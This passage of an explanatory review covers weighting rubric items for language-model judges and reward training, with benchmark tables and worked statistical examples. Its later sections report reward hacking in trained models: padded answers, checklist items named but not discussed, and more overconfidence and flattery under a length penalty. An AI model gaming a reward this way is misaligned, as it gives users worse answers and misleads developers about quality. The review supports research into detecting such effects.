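| Lays the advice out clearly | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

The ratios conflict slightly. The table gives risk three times the weight of the doctor item, and the doctor item three times the weight of layout, so risk should have nine times the weight of layout, but the table gives it only three. The method finds a compromise by taking the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The resulting weights are 0.58 for risk, 0.28 for the doctor item and 0.13 for layout. With these weights, answer A, which explains the risk well, scores 7.2, and the neatly formatted answer B scores 5.5.

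The largest eigenvalue measures how badly the ratios conflict. It equals the number of items when the ratios are perfectly consistent, and here it is 3.14 instead of 3. If the conflict exceeds a set limit, the model compares all the pairs again, using its earlier judgments and reasons, and the method keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

The test used six sets of preference pairs, with the same items and item scores for every weighting method.

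| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from comparisons | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.2% | 2.9 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 78.3% | 2.1 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.9% | 2.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 76.2% | 4.2 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 5.79% is relative to the equal-weights score, so it corresponds to the 4.2 points in the last row. The gains are probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose *α* and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark. Asking the model for all the weights at once was less dependable, and did worse than equal weights on both chat benchmarks.

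These gains are all in agreement with preference labels, so they could partly reflect a taste that the model shares with the raters. The method doesn't use the labels, which protects it from the quirks of any particular group of raters. But developers train language models on human preferences, and a model may have learned from them that a friendly tone or a full explanation is important. The 2.1-point gain on JudgeBench is somewhat reassuring, because the labels there depend on which answer is objectively correct.

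The method also depends on the model's knowledge. *Not All Criteria Matter* warns that a model may lack the medical knowledge to judge which items matter, and suggests adding comparisons made by experts. An expert could compare two items more easily than assign points from −10 to 10, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items form 45 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders makes 90 questions per prompt.

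### Correcting cheap labels with clean ones

None of these alternatives to fitting measures how biased the labels are. A developer can measure this bias by collecting clean labels, which are judgments gathered in a way that removes or weakens the suspected bias. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist could compare the two answers with all formatting removed and check each claim against a reference. Such judgments are expensive, so the developer might have 300 of them and 10,000 ordinary labels.

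Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite evidence from other fields that training on the true outcome, where available, improves accuracy and reduces racial disparities. But with only 300 clean labels, a fit to them alone would be imprecise. Two statistical methods from 2023, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference, treat the cheap labels as predictions of the clean ones and use the clean set to estimate how far off those predictions are.

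Write *y* for the cheap label on a pair and *q* for the clean one. The developer draws a random sample of the pairs that already have cheap labels and obtains a clean label for each. For least squares, the corrected weights are

*w* = (weights fitted to *y* on all pairs) + (weights fitted to *q* − *y* on the clean pairs)

In the length example, the first fit gives contaminated weights of 0.501 for accuracy and 0.630 for thoroughness. The clean label equals quality, so the gap *q* − *y* is −0.5 times length. Fitting this gap to the two items gives +0.099 for accuracy and −0.330 for thoroughness, and adding these to the first weights restores 0.6 and 0.3. The developer doesn't need to measure length or suspect that it affects the labels. The correction handles both contamination and deficiency, because the gap between the labels contains both.

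Design-based supervised learning also works when some pairs are more likely to enter the clean sample than others. Each pair gets a corrected label,

*ỹ* = *y* + (*R*/*π*) × (*q* − *y*)

where *π* is the probability that the developer chose the pair for the clean sample, and *R* is 1 if the pair was chosen and 0 if not. With *π* at 5%, one pair in twenty has its gap counted twenty times and the other nineteen keep their cheap labels. On average over the random draw, *ỹ* equals *q* for every pair. The word "design" refers to the sampling probabilities, which are known because the developer set them.

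The corrected labels also work in a Bradley–Terry fit. If *y* and *q* are 1 when the rater chose A and 0 otherwise, a corrected label can be as extreme as −19 or 20, which makes no sense as a choice. But the logistic loss is linear in the label, so its average over the random draw still equals the loss with clean labels on every pair.

Whether the cheap labels improve precision depends on how well they track the clean ones. Suppose that answers also have merits that no rubric item covers, with a variance of 0.5, and that both kinds of rater recognise them. Three hundred clean labels alone would estimate the thoroughness weight to within about ±0.08. Adding 10,000 cheap labels narrows this to about ±0.05, roughly what 900 clean labels would achieve. Precision improves because both labels record these merits, which therefore cancel out when one label is subtracted from the other. If careless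 clicking makes the cheap labels very noisy, the combined estimate can be less precise than one from the clean labels alone. A later version of prediction-powered inference guards against this by giving the cheap labels less weight when they predict the clean ones poorly.

### What the clean set must satisfy

The clean pairs have to be a random sample of the pairs used for fitting, and every pair must have a known, non-zero chance of selection. A developer who sent only the easy pairs to the pharmacist would measure the bias on easy pairs and apply that figure to hard ones. Keeping only unanimous clean verdicts would cause a similar problem.

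Because the pairs must be sampled at random, the developer has to remove the length bias from the judgments and leave the mix of pairs alone, for example by having someone check the facts in answers of any length. Using only pairs with equally long answers would give no correction, because the ordinary labels on those pairs are also free of length bias and the gap *q* − *y* is zero. These pairs can still be used to fit the weights directly. In the example, fitting the ordinary labels on them alone gives the correct weights of 0.6 and 0.3, provided that the items matter as much there as elsewhere.

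The clean label also has to be right on average, because any consistent taste among the clean raters will bias the weights. If the pharmacists had a taste for length of 0.2, compared with the annotators' 0.5, the corrected weights would be 0.56 and 0.43. These are much better than 0.50 and 0.63, but they reflect the pharmacists' policy rather than target quality.

Removing the formatting can make the corrected weight on layout too low. If a clear layout helps patients follow the advice, it is part of target quality, and a plain-text comparison leaves it out. As with style control, the developer has to decide how much layout should count before designing the clean labels.

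The clean set also needs to resemble the answers the rubric will score. Bias measured on one generation of models may differ from bias on the next, particularly if the new models write longer or more confident-sounding answers. A developer can draw a fresh clean sample from time to time, which costs far less than relabelling everything.

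## What happens when a model is trained on the rubric

Developers evaluating a model use the rubric to score existing answers, but in training the total score becomes a reward. The model typically writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them on the rubric, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. After thousands of rounds, the model writes whatever kind of answer scores well, including kinds that no annotator compared.

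Training on the rubric makes a small error in the weights more serious. In the earlier example, length-biased labels produced weights of 0.50 for accuracy and 0.63 for thoroughness, when the true weights were 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose a model can make its answers one standard deviation more thorough by adding claims it is unsure of, but this lowers accuracy by one standard deviation. The rubric total rises by 0.13 and quality falls by 0.3. In an evaluation, the error matters only for pairs of answers that happen to differ in this way, but during training the model can make this change in every answer and repeat it for as long as the total keeps rising.

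Most training methods also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the best model under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score ÷ *β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.05, a lead of 0.13 makes the less accurate answer about 13 times as likely, relative to the other one, as it was before training. Ferrara and colleagues' planted biases had a similar effect, turning the raters' moderate preference for some names into a nearly absolute one in the trained model.

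The overall size of the weights now also matters. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving *β*, so two rubrics with identical held-out agreement can produce different models. Some algorithms rescale the scores during training, which makes the overall size matter less.

### Longer answers without rater bias

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, and a strong judge model scored responses against the rubric items.

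The researchers sorted the items by what the judge had to check. Presence items reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting. Fault items require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content.

| Kind of item | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.525 |
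| Fault | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

The correlations compare answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Safety disclaimers improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

Three stronger judge models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Answers that satisfied more presence items also tended to contain more false claims, but mostly because they contained more claims overall, and the share of claims that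 were false didn't rise.

Length-biased raters could produce the same growth in length, but nobody fitted these weights to human preferences. Such growth alone therefore doesn't show that a rubric is contaminated.

The earlier example shows how weak a sign it is. If accuracy, thoroughness and length in the model's answers are normally distributed and keep the same correlations as before throughout training, the formula above implies that each feature rises in proportion to its correlation with the rubric total. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, once the total has risen by three of its own standard deviations.

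| Weights used in training | Rise in length | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.72 | 3.00 |
| Equal | 1.12 | 2.91 |
| Fitted to length-biased labels | 1.24 | 2.84 |

Training a model on the rubric makes its answers longer even with the true weights. Equal weights, which involve no rater bias, lengthen answers nearly as much as the contaminated weights do.

The contaminated weights also lead to only slightly lower quality here, but only because the calculation keeps the correlations fixed. Accuracy and thoroughness tend to rise together in the answers the model wrote at the start of training. Quality starts to fall once the model learns to write answers that are more thorough but less accurate, as in the tradeoff described above.

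Contamination would probably have made the medical results worse, because fitting the rubric weights to the choices of annotators who like long answers would shift even more weight to presence items.

### Changing the weights

If the balance between presence and fault items causes the problem, different weights might solve it. This approach had little success in two later studies that used RubricHub's medical rubrics.

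*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on two sets of items from HealthBench, the medical benchmark. "Coverage" is the usual HealthBench score, based on items written for each conversation. "Appropriateness" uses items that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These items check whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

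| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, items reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician items for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

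Reweighting the items made no difference beyond the normal variation between training runs. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length was not the main cause of the decline in appropriateness. Combining the same items differently recovered about a third of the loss.

According to the study, this happens because a sum lets easy items compensate for a missed essential one. To test this, the study edited the original model's answers before any training and measured the change in reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Weights alone could prevent this only if the essential item outweighed everything the model could easily add.

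The effect also depends on the task. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the study does not establish.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, tried a more targeted change. They had a language model raise the weights of the fault items, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the reweighted rubric. Its answers averaged 9,106 characters, compared with 9,195 under the original rubric weights and 2,432 before training. A judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before training only 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% under the original rubric weights. On HealthBench, the same change lowered the win rate slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%.

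One likely reason is that the rubrics contain so few fault items. Tripling the weight of each one would raise their share of the total weight only from about 9% to 22%. A fault item also penalises only the faults its author thought of, and a model can learn others during training.

Ryu and colleagues had much more success with a reward that checked the whole answer. They split each answer into sentences and measured precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and factually correct. The reward was the harmonic mean of precision and the rubric score, so a very low value on either kept the reward low even when the other was high. Answers now averaged 3,533 characters and beat the original model's answers 68.0% of the time, while the rubric score fell only from 35.7 to 32.5.

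These results suggest that correcting contaminated weights may not be enough to make a rubric safe to train on. Weights may still matter, though, because neither study started with weights distorted by raters' tastes, and each tried only one way of changing the weights.

### When one bias replaces another

A developer could instead penalise length directly. Lamparth and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in place of a rubric. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the reward

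reward model's score − *λ* × (length in tokens ÷ 100)

with *λ* set to 0, 4 or 8, and repeated each setting four times with different random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

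The third row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence was uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both to change.

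Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Penalising length discourages hedging, because phrases like "this may depend on" add length, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Once length earned less reward, the model had more to gain from sounding sure. The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence itself lowered trivia accuracy, because the penalty may also have removed words that helped the model reach the right answer.

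Flattery could be another substitute. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although their measure of flattery didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

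### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the substitution

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as by checking how often the corrected reward picks the better one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably show whether a bias has gone or has moved. For example, a reward might add up an answer's length, confidence and true quality, each with a weight of 1, and the developer might correct it by deleting the length term.

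1. For each test answer, a test can use its length, confidence and true quality, and its reward before and after the correction. Every possible test score is some calculation on these numbers.
2. Now take four starting models whose own answers differ in how length goes together with confidence and quality. The test answers come from elsewhere, so the numbers in step 1, and every score based on them, are the same for all four.
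3. Train each model on the original reward and, separately, on the corrected one. The correction makes answers shorter, and it also increases whatever goes with shortness in that model's answers.

With *β* at 1 and every feature on a standard scale, deleting the length term changes confidence and quality by minus their correlations with length. Invented correlations are enough to produce four different outcomes:

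| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Quality improves, but another bias grows |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Knowing the true quality of every test answer doesn't help, because what differs between the rows is how each model's own answers vary.

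The theorem proves that these cases can occur but doesn't establish how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. A developer can get some idea of what training will do by measuring the correlations in the starting model's own answers, although those correlations may change as training changes the model.

### Measuring the trained model's answers

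The remedy is to train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare their answers. If quality rises and no other surface feature changes, the correction has worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this evidence is sufficient, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The evidence is hard to collect because someone has to measure true quality and decide which features to track.

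They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and using two or more starting models from different families. Full training isn't always necessary to see what the reward favours. A developer can instead have a model write many answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, which takes less compute. Finding no substitution rules it out only among the features the developer measured.

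Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported all of it. Twelve showed that quality improved after training, but not what happened to the other features. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. The other 13 didn't measure the trained model's quality. Many of these corrections may still work despite the missing evidence.

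One of the retests shows that a correction can look better than it is. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The second result matters more for training, which usually compares answers to the same prompt.

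### Which results apply to fitted weights

Lamparth and colleagues' theorem covers any numerical reward, including a rubric total, so it applies to fitted weights without further testing. Fitting a weight for length and then dropping it from the score is the kind of correction they describe. If annotators also like confident answers, the remaining weights may still reward confidence, and held-out labels can't show what a model trained on those weights will do. The training formula also implies that training tends to exploit errors in the weights, whatever caused them.

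None of the training experiments above used rubric weights fitted to human preference labels, so their results apply to fitted weights only by analogy. The length-penalty experiment is similar in that reward models are trained on preferences, but a reward model has no separate items or weights. The medical experiments used rubrics, but their weights came from other sources. Fitted weights on presence items would probably lengthen answers too, but how much of the added length would come from the raters' bias is unknown.

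*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early study of this kind of training, suggested learned weights as future work. Some newer systems use preferences to train the model that writes the rubric. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers emotional-support conversations, this model sets both the items and their weights. It earns a higher reward when the rubric favours the reply that people preferred. A second reward encourages it to give the most weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply used most. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives its rubric-writing model +1 for recovering the human preference and −1 for failing, with a small bonus in some cases for doing so with the fewest items.

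Under both of these preference rewards, a rubric that favours a reply for its length can earn as much as one that favours it for its substance. The model trained with *Auto-Rubric* gained under style control, which is some evidence about surface features, but *Auto-Rubric* fits no numerical weights.

A direct test would train the same starting model on the same items with three sets of weights: fitted to ordinary labels, equal, and corrected with clean labels. Each run should stop at the same distance from the starting model, because otherwise larger weights could look worse just by pushing the model further. Researchers would then measure length, formatting, confidence and quality in each trained model's answers, using judges who don't share the suspected bias. In the worked example, fitted and equal weights differ by only 0.12 standard deviations in how much they lengthen answers, so the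 test would need many prompts and several training runs to detect a difference that small.
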